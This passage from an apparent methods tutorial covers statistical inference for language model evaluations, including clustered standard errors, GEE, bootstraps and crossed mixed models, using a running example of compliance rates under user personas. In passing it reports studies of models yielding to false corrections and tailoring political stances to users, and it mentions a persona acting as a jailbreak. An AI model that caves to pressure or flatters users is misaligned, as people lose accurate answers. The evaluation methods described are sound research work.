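The descriptions of those groups are samples, since each is only one of many possible lines of text. In the running example, the 10-point gap between the exact lines that describe the nurse and the student has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the gap is four standard errors wide. Suppose that different descriptions of the same occupation vary in compliance with a standard deviation of 3 points. A claim about nurses and students in general then has a variance of 0.000624 + 2 × 0.0009 = 0.002424 and a standard error of 4.9 points, which makes the gap only just significant.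 If the testers wrote five descriptions of each occupation and used each one once per request, the standard error would fall to about 3.1 points with the same number of responses. Occupation would be a fixed factor in this design, and description would be a random factor nested in it.

Other evaluations use personas to represent a population of users, which requires some way of sampling from that population. The usual shortcut is to have a language model write the personas, but this can distort the sample. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, using personas for models to adopt when answering surveys. They sampled basic profiles from census data on the joint distribution of age, sex, race and state. Six open language models then added detail, from income and occupation up to free-form life stories, producing about a million personas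 in total.

Li and colleagues used the personas to simulate the 2024 US presidential election, with Llama 3.1 70B both writing the personas and voting as them. The basic census profiles gave results closest to the real vote. As the model-written content increased, the simulated voters moved left, until every state voted Democratic. The personas' tastes also shifted, for instance towards environmentally friendly cars and the film *La La Land*. The drift was similar when other models wrote the personas or cast the votes.

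These personas expressed opinions, and the effect on refusals could be smaller or go in another direction. But the experiment does show that personas written by a language model are a sample of the people the model tends to describe. A random effect for such personas measures how much they differ from each other, not whether all of them are, say, more educated or more cheerful than real users. Even a perfect census sample would represent residents rather than the users of a particular product, whose share of students or nurses may be quite different.

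The ten occupations in the running example are neither a legal list nor a sample from a population, and the same is true of many published persona sets. With such a set, the justified claim is usually about those personas only, which here means these ten, with a standard error of 2.1 points. The 2.9-point figure still roughly indicates how much the rate might change with another set of the same kind, though ten personas give only a poor estimate of how much personas vary.

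### Models

Treating models as a sample is harder to justify than treating items or personas that way. An evaluation usually includes only a few models, and the testers pick them because they are popular, new or cheap to run. Readers also tend to care about the specific models. A company that wants to buy a particular model needs to know how that model behaves, and the average over its competitors is of little use.

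A claim such as "language models comply more readily with nurses" goes beyond the models tested, so by Yarkoni's definition model should be treated as a random factor. But it is hard to say what population the tested models are a sample of. If the population is the models available today, the most widely used ones may all be in the evaluation already. If it includes next year's models, nobody can sample from it, and developers will train those models differently, sometimes in response to the evaluation's results.

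Models are also related to each other. Versions from one developer share training data and methods, and developers sometimes train a new model on the outputs of another company's model. Suppose an evaluation covers 20 models, five from each of four families, and half of the variance between models lies between families. If the total variance between models is σ², the variance of the average is 0.5σ²/4 + 0.5σ²/20 = 0.15σ². Twenty unrelated models would give 0.05σ², so these 20 estimate the average less precisely than seven unrelated models would. An analysis that included a random effect for models but none for families would give a standard error too small by a factor of about 1.7.

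Treating models as a sample is therefore most defensible when a study covers many models from many developers and tests whether a pattern is widespread. In smaller studies, it is better to report each model separately and note how many show the pattern. Lin goes further and recommends limiting claims to particular model versions and dates, because providers sometimes update a model without announcing it.

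### Yarkoni's argument and the replies

Evaluators can choose whether to treat a factor as fixed or random only if it varies in their data. Yarkoni argues that the factors that don't vary are the more serious problem in psychology. A verbal claim and a statistical model each imply a range of situations in which they should hold, and the statistics support the claim only if the two ranges roughly match. Psychologists routinely treat participants as random, but they also generalise over stimuli, tasks, instructions and research sites, often after testing only one of each. Leaving such a factor out of the model amounts to assuming that it has exactly zero effect.

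Yarkoni's main example is a study in which Alogna and colleagues replicated a well-known memory experiment at 31 sites with more than 2,000 participants. People who watched a video of a criminal and then described his appearance were worse at recognising him later than people who listed countries and capitals instead. Alogna and colleagues called the effect robust. But every site showed the same video, so Yarkoni argues that the study supports a conclusion only about that video.

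With one video, the data can't show how much the effect varies between videos. Yarkoni therefore refitted the analysis several times, each time assuming a different amount of variation. The original effect was clearly above zero. When he set the variation between videos to 0.05, below the 0.075 that he estimated between sites, the 95% interval already included negative values. At 0.5, about the level of the residual variation, the estimate was "essentially worthless". (Yarkoni calls these figures variances, but a yes/no outcome can't have a variance above 0.25, so at least the 0.5 is probably a standard deviation.)

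The same calculation works for the running example. Every persona appears in a line at the start of the user's message, and the testers never tried another position or format. Suppose compliance rates vary between reasonable formats with a standard deviation of 5 points. With only one format, the full between-format variance of 0.0025 adds to the variance of the mean, which rises from 0.000831 to 0.003331. The standard error doubles from 2.9 to 5.8 points. Data from one format can't test the assumed 5 points, but leaving the term out amounts to assuming that compliance rates don't vary between formats.

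In the preprint of *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni wrote that "most" statistical tests in psychology do not match the claims they are meant to support. The abstract of the published version (2020) softens this to "many applications". The journal printed 38 commentaries on the paper, and some commentators rejected its argument altogether.

One of them, *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), objects that nobody can define the full range of ways to test a psychological concept, so nobody can sample from that range. A concept such as memory is also more than the collection of tests for it. The commentary holds that psychology already evaluates how far a finding generalises in two established ways, by looking for cases that would refute it and by accumulating cases that confirm it.

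This objection has some force for evaluations too, because nobody can list every possible test of whether a model is "harmless", but it applies to some factors more than others. Testers can define a population of requests, such as the messages users sent to a product last month, and sample from it. Looking for refutations also suits some safety claims better than others. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a model never reveals a lethal dose, with no need for sampling theory, but no single response can refute a claimed compliance rate of 20%.

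Another commentary, *Observing effects in various contexts won’t give us general psychological theories* (2021), argues that generalisation comes from a theory of what different situations have in common, and that repeating an observation in many settings can't replace one. It adds that people's behaviour changes when their knowledge changes, so past observations are a poor guide to future behaviour. Language models also change when their developers retrain them, so a standard error from last year's version doesn't apply to this year's. If testers knew why a model complies more with nurses, for example because it responds to any stated professional purpose, they could predict its behaviour with pharmacists without testing that persona. They would still need a sample of requests to check the prediction, though. Most evaluations don't start from such a theory, and estimates of how often something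 happens usually have to rely on sampling.

Yarkoni also asks for less than some of the replies suggest. He accepts that many factors have negligible effects and that researchers can't model all of them. But he insists that researchers who leave out a factor that probably matters should limit their claim accordingly.

### Random effects without random sampling

A statistician could object that the formulas for random effects assume items are drawn at random from a population, and that most items in this field weren't. In the running example, the testers had no list of borderline requests to draw from, so they wrote down 100 ideas. On this view, the 2.1-point standard error describes a sampling procedure that never took place, and it makes results from a convenience sample look more precise than is justified.

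But testers who leave out the random effect and report the smaller standard error are still making an assumption if they write about "borderline requests" in general. They are assuming that other requests would give the same average result, which is less plausible than assuming that these 100 are typical. Yarkoni accepts that no factor is truly fixed, since no two experiments are exactly alike, and treats the choice as a practical one between two idealisations. Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators adopt an explicit statistical model, and NIST adds that they should disclose its assumptions. Testers who include a random effect for items show readers that they regard their items as typical of a wider group, so readers who disagree know which assumption to dispute.

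This is a good argument for using a random effect, but a weaker one for trusting the standard error it produces. The standard error depends on the assumption that the items are typical, which can be wrong even when it is stated openly. With a convenience sample, the interval is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, because it accounts for chance in the choice of items but not for bias. Testers who can't describe the population in a sentence should limit their claim to the items they used.

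The assumption can also be tested by having a second team write 100 borderline requests from the same one-sentence description, without seeing the first set, and send them to the same model under the same ten personas. If both sets are samples from one population, the difference between the two compliance rates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.000431), or 2.9 points, and should be below 5.8 points 95% of the time. A difference of 12 points would suggest that the teams had different kinds of request in mind. The test can't detect a bias that both teams share, so the second team should differ from the first in ways that might matter, such as profession, country or native language.

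## How do clustered errors, GEE and resampling handle dependence?

The standard errors so far come from variance components that the running example supplies. Real testers have only the 5,000 responses. They can estimate the components with a mixed model, or they can use methods that don't model the sources of the correlation. For these methods, testers only need to know which responses share an item, a persona or some other label. They then calculate the standard error from how much scores that share a label deviate from the average together.

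### Miller's clustered standard error

Social scientists have long used clustered standard errors, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to apply them to language models. A cluster here might be all the answers to questions about one passage of text. The formula starts from the naive standard error and adds a term for every pair of responses in the same cluster:

SE(clustered)² = SE(naive)² + (1/n²) × Σ (s(j) − s̄)(s(k) − s̄)

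Here n is the number of responses, s̄ is their average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different responses j and k that share a cluster. If both scores in a pair are above average, or both are below, the product of their deviations from s̄ is positive and increases the variance. If the scores in a cluster are unrelated, these products roughly cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the naive one.

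Suppose a model answers two questions about each of two passages, and gets both right for the first passage and both wrong for the second. The average is 0.5 and every score is 0.5 away from it, so the naive variance of the average is 4 × 0.25/16 = 0.0625 (ignoring small-sample corrections). Each passage has two ordered pairs of answers, and the four pairs together add another 0.0625. The total is 0.125, the same variance we would get from two independent answers.

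Miller compared the clustered and naive standard errors on results from Anthropic's models. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. For RACE-H, a similar test with only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10. For MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88. Using the design effect formula, we can estimate the correlation within clusters as about 0.3 for MGSM, 0.1 for RACE-H and, very roughly, 0.5 for DROP. DROP therefore has the largest clusters and the most similar answers within them. Miller concluded that the confidence intervals in the technical report on the Llama 3 models were probably too narrow for reading tests.

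MGSM has a crossed design, since every problem appears in every language. Clustering by problem treats the problems as a sample and the ten languages as fixed. That suits a claim about these ten languages, but a claim about languages in general would need a wider interval.

In the running example, clustering on items also treats the personas as fixed and gives a standard error of 2.1 points. This matches the earlier result from the item averages because the two methods are equivalent when all clusters are the same size.

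### Paired differences

Testers often care less about a model's score than about the difference between two scores on the same items. Miller recommends taking the difference d(i) on each item first, and calculating the standard error from the n differences:

SE(paired)² = Σ (d(i) − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))

The squared standard error of the paired difference between A and B equals SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B), where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The higher the correlation, the more pairing helps. In the running example, the nurse's and the student's compliance rates each have a standard error of 2.7 points across requests. If the testers treated the two rates as independent, the standard error of the gap would be 3.8 points. But the two personas' averages on each request have a correlation of 0.56, so the paired standard error is 2.5 points, which matches the earlier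 calculation from the variance components.

When the two scores are equally variable, pairing reduces the variance by a share equal to the correlation. (In a worked example with a correlation of 0.5, Miller reports a reduction of one third, but his formula gives one half.) Pairing can also be combined with clustering. If the 100 requests cover 20 topics, the testers can take the difference for each request and then cluster the differences by topic. A paired test can also be written as a simple mixed model.

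Software now makes these calculations easy. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that takes a table of scores and returns paired tests, confidence intervals and bootstraps over whole clusters. As a demonstration, Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after a Holm correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons.

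Chandrahas could not pair the models' answers because the public scores were only averages, and notes that pairing might leave fewer than three gaps that do not survive the correction. It could well leave none. The three gaps are between 2.2 and 2.4 unpaired standard errors wide. If the models' answers had a correlation of 0.5, they would be at least 3.1 paired standard errors wide and would survive the correction. Leaderboards that publish only averages therefore make real differences harder to confirm.

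The library's table has columns for the item, the model, the score, the repeat and an optional subset such as a subject area, but none for a persona or a wording. Its bootstrap resamples one kind of cluster at a time, so testers with crossed data need additional tools.

### Clustering on two factors

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, extended clustered standard errors to crossed groups. (This is the economist Douglas Miller, while the author of the evaluation paper is Evan Miller.) In the running example, their formula is:

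V(two-way) = V(item) + V(persona) − V(combination)

Each V is a variance with ordinary clustering on the factor in brackets. V(item) includes every pair of responses to the same request, and V(persona) includes every pair under the same persona. Pairs that share both are in both terms, so the formula subtracts them once. The formula assumes that responses that share neither are uncorrelated.

| Clustering | Variance of the compliance rate | Standard error |
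|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.000032 | 0.6 points |
| Combinations | 0.000075 | 0.9 points |
| Items | 0.000431 | 2.1 points |
| Personas | 0.000431 | 2.1 points |
| Items and personas | 0.000787 | 2.8 points |
| True value | 0.000831 | 2.9 points |

The testers would get these values on average. The two-way figure is slightly too low because the testers don't know the true compliance rate and have to measure deviations from the sample average. If the 100 requests happen to be mild, they raise every persona's average and the overall average by the same amount, so this error cancels out of V(persona).

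Cameron and colleagues tested the formula on the earnings of 1,358,623 women from 50 US states over 21 years. In each of 1,000 trials, they invented a law and assigned it to states and years at random, so it could not have affected anyone's pay. A test at the 5% level that ignored the clusters found a significant effect in 93% of trials. With clustering on one factor, the figure was still above 17%, and with two-way clustering it was 8.9%.

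The formula also works for logistic regression and for more than two factors. With wordings as a third sampled factor, the testers would add the three variances clustered on single factors, subtract the three clustered on pairs of factors, and add the one clustered on all three. Nested factors need no extra terms. For example, if requests are nested in topics, clustering on topics already includes every pair of responses to the same request.

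Two-way clustering can produce an impossible negative variance when testers compare particular personas. In a regression with a separate rate for each persona, the residuals (the differences between the scores and the predicted rates) add up to zero within every persona, which makes V(persona) zero. For the gap between nurse and student, V(item) is 0.000624 and V(combination) is 0.001424, so the two-way variance is −0.0008. This happens because the testers have treated the personas as both fixed and random. If the personas are fixed, clustering on items alone gives the correct standard error of 2.5 points.

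Negative variances can also occur by chance, mostly when there are few clusters and little correlation. In that case, Cameron and colleagues suggest using the larger of the two one-way standard errors. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering*, propose always using the largest of the two-way and both one-way standard errors, because a two-way variance can also be positive but far too small. A simpler alternative is to skip the subtraction, so that the variance can never be negative, but it is then about twice what it should be if the responses are independent.

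### Survey questions and user biographies

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, used two-way clustering to check whether models adjust their political stance to suit the user. They placed a short user biography, such as one describing a liberal Black man in his forties with a secondary education, before each of 116 questions based on national election surveys. Combining three ideologies, ten races, three genders, six ages and five levels of education gave 2,700 profiles, or about 313,000 inputs per model. For each of eight models, they fitted a linear regression of stance, scored on a five-point scale, on all five traits.

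Almost any difference in a table of this size is significant with naive standard errors. Clustering on questions and profiles increased the 176 standard errors by a median factor of 2.8, and 28 coefficients lost significance. Eighteen of those were race coefficients, which left 51 of the 72 for race significant. The standard errors for ideology grew by a factor of 8 to 19, but all 16 ideology coefficients remained significant at p < 0.001. A liberal user, for example, shifted the answers by about 0.5 to 0.9 points compared with a neutral one.

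Macmillan-Scott and colleagues attribute the much wider standard errors for ideology to the number of profiles. All responses to one profile share the same ideology, so there are at most 2,700 independent observations of it. But the same is true of race and gender, so this doesn't explain why ideology differs from them. A profile also has no more than 116 responses, so even perfect correlation within profiles would widen a standard error by a factor of only √116, or about 10.8. The larger increases must come mostly from the questions, probably because a user's ideology changes the answer much more on some questions than on others. The average effect then depends on which questions the surveys happened to include.

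### Generalized estimating equations

Clustering corrects the error bar without changing the estimate. Generalized estimating equations (GEE), which the biostatisticians Liang and Zeger introduced in 1986, also use the correlation within clusters to weight each response. A GEE analysis has four steps.

1. Write a mean equation, which describes how the average response depends on the conditions. To compare the nurse with the student, it could be logit(rate) = β₀ + β₁ × nurse, where "nurse" is 1 for the nurse and 0 for the student.
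2. Choose a working correlation, which is a guess about how responses in the same cluster are related. An "independence" structure sets all correlations to zero. An "exchangeable" structure has one correlation for every pair. For repeated measurements of a patient, analysts often use a correlation that fades with time.
3. Find the coefficients for which the weighted residuals add up to zero. The software then re-estimates the correlation from the residuals, updates the weights and repeats the process until the results settle.
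4. Calculate the standard errors from the actual residuals in each cluster, with a formula known as the sandwich variance.

The equation in step 3 is Σ D′V⁻¹(y − μ) = 0, where the sum is over clusters. For each cluster, y contains the scores and μ contains the rates that the mean equation predicts. V is the covariance matrix that the working correlation implies, and D describes how μ changes with the coefficients.

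Hanley, Negassa and colleagues (2003), in *Statistical Analysis of Correlated Data Using Generalized Estimating Equations*, work through a small example by hand with two households. None of the three people in the first has a given condition, and four of the five in the second do. The simple average is 4/8 = 0.50, while the average of the two household rates is 0.40. With an exchangeable correlation r, each person in a household of n gets a weight of 1/(1 + (n − 1)r), which is one divided by the design effect. The calculation converges at r = 0.45, which gives weights of 0.53 in the small household and 0.36 in the large one, and a weighted rate of 0.42.

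The weights add up to 3.39, so the eight people are worth about 3.4 independent ones. If we trust the estimated correlation, the standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58/3.39) = 0.27. The sandwich formula instead uses the distance of each household's actual rate from 0.42, and gives 0.28. When the two figures are close, as here, the working correlation is probably reasonable. (Two clusters are far too few for a real analysis.)

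A wrong working correlation does little harm. If the mean equation is correct, each residual has mean zero, so any weighted sum of them does too. The estimate therefore approaches the true value as the number of clusters grows, and a poor working correlation only makes it less precise. The sandwich variance also remains valid, because it depends on the observed residuals and not on the working correlation. Hanley and colleagues point out an exception when cluster size is related to the outcome. This could happen in an evaluation if the testers discarded unclear responses and these were mostly partial refusals.

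In the running example, every item gets the same weight because each has 50 responses. For the overall compliance rate, GEE with items as clusters gives the simple average of 20% and the item-clustered standard error of 2.1 points. The weights matter more in incomplete tables, such as the refusal study in which Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues ran only ten variations of each text. For comparisons on the logit scale, GEE coefficients describe averages over the population of items, so they do not mean the same thing as coefficients from a logistic mixed model.

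### GEE with crossed data

Standard GEE software allows only one grouping factor and treats responses in different groups as independent. Hanley and colleagues listed the lack of support for several levels of clustering as a limitation in 2003. If responses are grouped by request, the software ignores the correlation between the nurse's responses to different requests. Larger groups don't solve this, because shared personas and requests link all the responses in a crossed table. The nurse's locked-car response shares a persona with the nurse's painkiller response, which shares a request with the student's painkiller response. Only the whole table contains every correlated pair, and the sandwich formula doesn't work with only one cluster.

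One solution is to combine the independence structure with two-way clustering. The analyst fits the same regression three times, grouping the data by item, by persona and by item-persona combination. The coefficients are identical each time because the weights don't depend on the grouping. The analyst then combines the three variances using the formula of Cameron and colleagues. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, Miglioretti and Heagerty proposed the same variance in 2006.

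The other common solution is to group on one factor and include the others as fixed effects in the mean equation. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) did this in *Knowledge After Collapse*, a study of how models recover from false corrections. They selected factual questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings, then insisted on a wrong answer for up to four turns, or until the model adopted it. The five small models they tested did so 126 times in total. They then asked each question again after the full conversation, after edited versions of it, and in a fresh context.

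This produced 635 responses. The researchers fitted a GEE with questions as clusters, an exchangeable correlation, and fixed effects for history version, model and question source. The odds of a correct answer after the full conversation were 0.055 times the odds in a fresh context (95% interval 0.023 to 0.130).

However, this odds ratio doesn't describe any typical model. The published counts imply that Llama 3.2 3B was correct in 7 of 46 cases with the full history and 42 of 46 without it, a simple odds ratio of 0.017. The other four models combined were correct in 61 of 80 cases with the history and 72 of 80 without it, which gives 0.36. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is not common to all the models. Their test for differences between models was not significant (p = 0.14), but some combinations had almost no errors, and a version of the regression with separate effects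 for each model was unstable.

The sandwich variance allows for correlation between answers to the same question, but it can't correct a mean equation that assumes one effect for all models. The interval also doesn't cover changes in the test setup. When the researchers reran the Llama cases with corrected settings, the number of correct answers with the full history rose from 7 to 16.

### Resampling items, personas or both

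The bootstrap, which Długosz and colleagues applied to their maths templates, estimates uncertainty by simulation instead of a formula. In the running example, the computer would repeatedly draw 100 requests with replacement, keep all 50 responses to each, and recalculate the compliance rate. The standard deviation of these rates is about 2.1 points, the same as the standard error clustered by item, because every draw includes all ten personas.

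Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an ordinary average over many questions, since the formula gives the same answer. It is more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as the median compliance rate across requests. Dutta and colleagues used 10,000 bootstrap draws of whole questions for many of their comparisons. For one comparison, they edited 167 saved conversations from two models. The models repeated the false answer in 70 cases when the history presented it as fact and in 13 when it was presented as an unverified quotation. The difference was 34 percentage points, with an interval of 27.7 to 40.7. Drawing whole questions keeps both models' conversations about a question together, so the interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of models.

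The statistician Art Owen proposed the pigeonhole bootstrap, which treats both requests and personas as samples. In each round, the computer draws 100 requests and, separately, ten personas, both with replacement, and keeps the responses for every combination of the two. If it draws a request twice and a persona three times, each of the five responses to that combination counts six times. In the running example, this gives a standard error of about 2.9 points on average.

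That close match is partly luck. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling scheme gives exactly the right variance for the average of a crossed table. The pigeonhole bootstrap counts the variation between combinations and repeats about three times, once through the draw of requests, once through the draw of personas, and once through the two draws together. This adds little in the running example, because that variation contributes only 0.000031 of the total variance of 0.000831, and the excess happens to offset a slight underestimate of the other parts. If requests and personas made no difference, the standard error would be about 1.7 times too large, which at least errs on the side of caution.

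Cameron and colleagues propose avoiding the triple counting by running three separate bootstraps, over items, personas and their combinations, then adding the first two variances and subtracting the third. The resulting variance estimate has the same weaknesses as their formula, including that it can be negative.

### Ten personas or a dozen models

All these methods need many clusters of every kind, and ten personas are not many. The ten personas' average compliance rates have a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. Even if persona effects are normally distributed, ten values give a 95% interval for that standard deviation of about 4.5 to 12 points, or 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. A team that happens to draw ten similar personas will underestimate the variation and report an interval that is too narrow.

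Two-way clustered tests at the 5% level gave false positives 9.2% of the time in simulations by Cameron and colleagues with ten clusters of one kind and 100 of the other, and 12.6% of the time with ten of each. The variable tested differed partly between clusters, as a persona trait would. The problem is similar for claims about models in general. Didenko and colleagues, who compared 20 models, cite a common minimum of about 50 clusters and put the false-positive rate for panels of 11 to 20 models at 8% to 12%.

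The simplest remedy is to replace the multiplier of 1.96 with one from the t distribution, which has wider tails. The degrees of freedom are usually the smaller number of clusters minus one. With ten personas, the multiplier is 2.26, and the interval for the compliance rate runs from 13.7% to 26.3%. This interval is probably too wide, since about half the variance of the overall rate comes from the 100 requests. The correction may be too small for the effect of a persona trait, because the false-positive rates of 9.2% and 12.6% already include it.

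The choice of multiplier also affects the study of political stance. Besides the biographies, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested whether loaded terms and premises shift a model's answers, and they clustered these results by topic. The published p-values match a normal distribution, although there are only ten topics. Of the 40 effects, 38 were significant. All 38 would remain significant under a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, but the p-value of the weakest, at 2.46 standard errors, would rise from 0.014 to about 0.036.

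MacKinnon and colleagues recommend a cluster jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time, refits the regression and calculates the variance from the changes in the estimate. In their simulations of linear regressions, it was often surprisingly accurate when combined with the t distribution and the rule of using the largest standard error. The jackknife helps most when clusters differ in size or the regression has many coefficients. For a plain average in a complete table like the running example, it gives the same variance as clustering with the usual small-sample correction.

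Analysts can also avoid estimating a variance by using a randomisation test. Dutta and colleagues had two people write 12 new messages that pressed a model to accept a false answer, and compared each with their original wording. The new wordings reduced false adoptions by an average of 13 to 29 points across the three models tested. In two of the models, all 12 wordings shifted the rate in the same direction. If new wordings made no difference on average, and each effect was equally likely to be positive or negative, all 12 effects would have the same sign in only 2 of 4,096 cases, which gives the paper's p-value of 0.00049 for both models.

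This test treats the wordings as the sample and the questions as fixed, and it needs no estimate of how much wordings vary. It needs more than five wordings to reach significance at the 5% level, because with five the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

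## How do mixed models handle dependence?

A mixed model estimates how much requests, personas and their combinations raise or lower compliance. It requires more assumptions than clustered standard errors or GEE, but it also provides the variance components and an estimate for each individual request and persona.

### The crossed mixed model

Suppose the testers in the running example add two more models and send each of them the same 1,000 combinations five times, for 15,000 responses in total. A mixed model for these data is:

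y(i, p, m, r) = μ + α(m) + a(i) + b(p) + c(i, p) + e(i, p, m, r)

This extends the sum used earlier to find the variance of the compliance rate. The new term α(m) is the fixed effect of model m, which is the difference between its rate and the first model's. The term μ is now the first model's rate of 20%. The effects of the item, a(i), the persona, b(p), and their combination, c(i, p), are random intercepts. Each of these effects and the residual follows a normal distribution with mean zero and its own variance.

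The random intercepts account for the dependence. Two responses to the same request under different personas share a(i), which produces the correlation of 0.25 from the design effect calculation. Two responses to different requests under the same persona share b(p), which produces the correlation of 0.025. Responses that share both the request and the persona also share c(i, p), so their correlation is 0.054/0.16, or 0.34. The standard error of the first model's rate is still 2.9 points.

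The equation also assumes that a mild request is equally mild for all three models. All the random intercepts therefore cancel when we subtract one model's rate from another's, and the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.106/5,000), or 0.7 points. This standard error is too small if some requests affect the models differently. An analyst can allow for those differences by adding random slopes.

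In lme4, a free package for the statistical language R, the analyst would type:

```
lmer(comply ~ model + (1 | item) + (1 | persona) + (1 | item:persona), data = responses)
```

The tilde means "depends on". The 1 stands for an intercept, and the vertical bar means "for each", so `(1 | item)` gives each item its own intercept. To treat the ten personas as fixed, the analyst would replace `(1 | persona)` with `persona`.

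This version can predict impossible rates. A request one standard deviation below average (20 points) under a persona one standard deviation below average (6 points) has a predicted compliance rate of −6%. The logistic version avoids this by adding up the effects on the logit scale:

logit P(y = 1) = μ + α(m) + a(i) + b(p) + c(i, p)

A logistic mixed model has no residual term because the probability P already determines the variance of the repeats, P(1 − P). Its effects are differences in log-odds for a given request and persona. In lme4, the analyst changes `lmer` to `glmer` and adds `family = binomial`.

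### Crossed effects in psycholinguistics

Mixed models are much older than this notation, but most treatments assumed nested data, such as pupils in schools. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, brought crossed mixed models to psycholinguistics, along with software Bates had developed. *Examples of mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects and with binomial data* (2008), in the same journal issue, also argues for these models over the older analyses of variance.

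Baayen and colleagues explain the method with invented reaction times for three people who each respond to the same three words. The first person takes 466 milliseconds to respond to the first word. This is the average of 522.2, minus 26.2 because the person is fast, minus 28.3 because the word is easy, minus 2.0 for chance. An analyst with real data would see only the 466, and would have to infer the other numbers from how the same person responds to other words and how other people respond to the same word.

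They also simulated experiments in which the condition had no effect, and counted how often each analysis found one at the 5% level.

| Analysis | 8 people, 8 words | 20 people, 40 words |
|---|---:|---:|
| By-subject test (F1) | 31.0% | 23.8% |
| By-item test (F2) | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| Both F1 and F2 significant | 7.9% | 9.9% |
| Quasi-F | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Mixed model, simple t test | 8.8% | 5.5% |

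In the larger experiment, the mixed model does about as well as Clark's quasi-F, but it handles missing data better. When Baayen and colleagues deleted a fifth of the responses at random, the mixed model still had a false-positive rate of 5.2%, and it detected real effects slightly more often than the quasi-F (84% against 81%). This matters for evaluations that run only some of the possible combinations of prompt, persona and model.

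The 8.8% in the smaller experiment has the same cause as the problem with ten personas. The experiment's t test assumes that the precision of the variance estimates depends on the number of responses, but it depends more on the number of people and words. For linear mixed models, the Satterthwaite and Kenward–Roger corrections allow for this by reducing the degrees of freedom.

### How the software finds the estimates

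Maximum likelihood chooses the parameter values that make the observed responses most probable. It slightly underestimates variance components because it measures deviations from the estimated average as if that were the true average. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML), the default in `lmer`, corrects for this. With ten persona averages, maximum likelihood divides the sum of squared deviations by ten, while REML divides by nine, as in the usual formula for a sample variance.

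Mixed models are harder to fit when outcomes are yes/no. The probability of the observed responses depends on 100 request effects, ten persona effects and 1,000 combination effects. The analyst can't observe these effects, so the likelihood is an average over all their possible values, which is an integral in 1,110 dimensions with no exact formula. The integral would split into a small one for each group if the data were nested, but in crossed data the shared requests and personas connect all the responses. `glmer` approximates the integral in four steps.

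1. Guess the standard deviations of the three kinds of random effect.
2. Given that guess, find the most probable values of all 1,110 effects.
3. Replace the true probability surface with a normal curve that has the same peak and curvature, because the integral of a normal curve has a simple formula. This is the Laplace approximation.
4. Adjust the guess and repeat until the likelihood stops rising.

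The approximation is good when each effect is estimated from many responses. It can be poor for the combinations in a refusal evaluation with a single model, because each combination has only five responses, and often all five are refusals. The estimated variance between combinations may then be too small.

### Partial pooling

Once the software has the variance components, it can estimate the effect of each persona. It doesn't simply report the persona's own average. Suppose the testers try an eleventh persona, a security guard, with only ten requests, once each, and the model complies with six. The other personas have an average rate of 20% on the same ten requests. The guard's own rate is 60%, but it comes from ten responses. Ignoring the persona altogether would give 20%. A mixed model gives a compromise between the two, called partial pooling:

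estimate = overall rate + w × (persona's rate − overall rate)

w = σ²(persona) / (σ²(persona) + V)

V is the variance of the persona's observed rate around its true rate. If the other personas' responses already establish how hard the ten requests are, only the combinations and the residual contribute to V, which is (0.01 + 0.106)/10 = 0.0116. The weight w is 0.004/0.0156 = 0.26, and the estimate is 20% + 0.26 × 40 points, or about 30%. For the nurse, who has 500 responses, V is 0.0003 and w is 0.93, so the estimate moves only from 30% to 29.3%.

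Partial pooling reduces the average error across personas, because extreme results from small samples are mostly luck, but safety testers don't always care about the average error. The guard's estimate has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so a 95% interval runs from 20% to 41% and excludes the 60% that the testers observed. The interval is this narrow because the regression assumes that personas follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 points, which makes a persona that triples the compliance rate almost impossible. If "I'm a security guard" is an effective jailbreak, partial pooling will remove most of the effect from the estimate until the testers collect more data. They should treat six compliances out of ten as a reason to send the other 90 requests, whatever the pooled estimate is.

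### Six models on the same questions

For two models that answer the same questions, a mixed model gives the same result as Miller's paired test. Mandujano Reyes (2026) shows this in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* for a linear regression with a fixed effect for model and an intercept for each question. Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes the question's intercept, so the error depends only on how much the differences vary, as in Miller's formula. The regression's F statistic is the square of the paired t statistic, and the p-values are identical. Unlike the paired test, the regression extends to any number of models.

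Mandujano Reyes applied a mixed model to results from six open language models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,497 questions in 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. A first version with a random intercept for subject but not for question gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two language models. Adding a random intercept for each question reduced it to 0.0130, close to the typical paired standard error of 0.0128.

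We can reproduce both figures from the published residual variances, since the standard error is √(2 × residual/1,497). Adding the question term lowers the residual from 0.1834 to 0.1265, because the question intercepts absorb the variance due to differences in question difficulty. The subject intercept hardly helps, because subjects account for little of the variance. Every model also answers questions in every subject, so an easy subject raises all six scores and cancels from the differences.

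Leaving out the item term makes comparisons between models look less precise than they are, but it makes the estimated accuracy of a single model look more precise than it is, because differences between questions don't cancel in that estimate.

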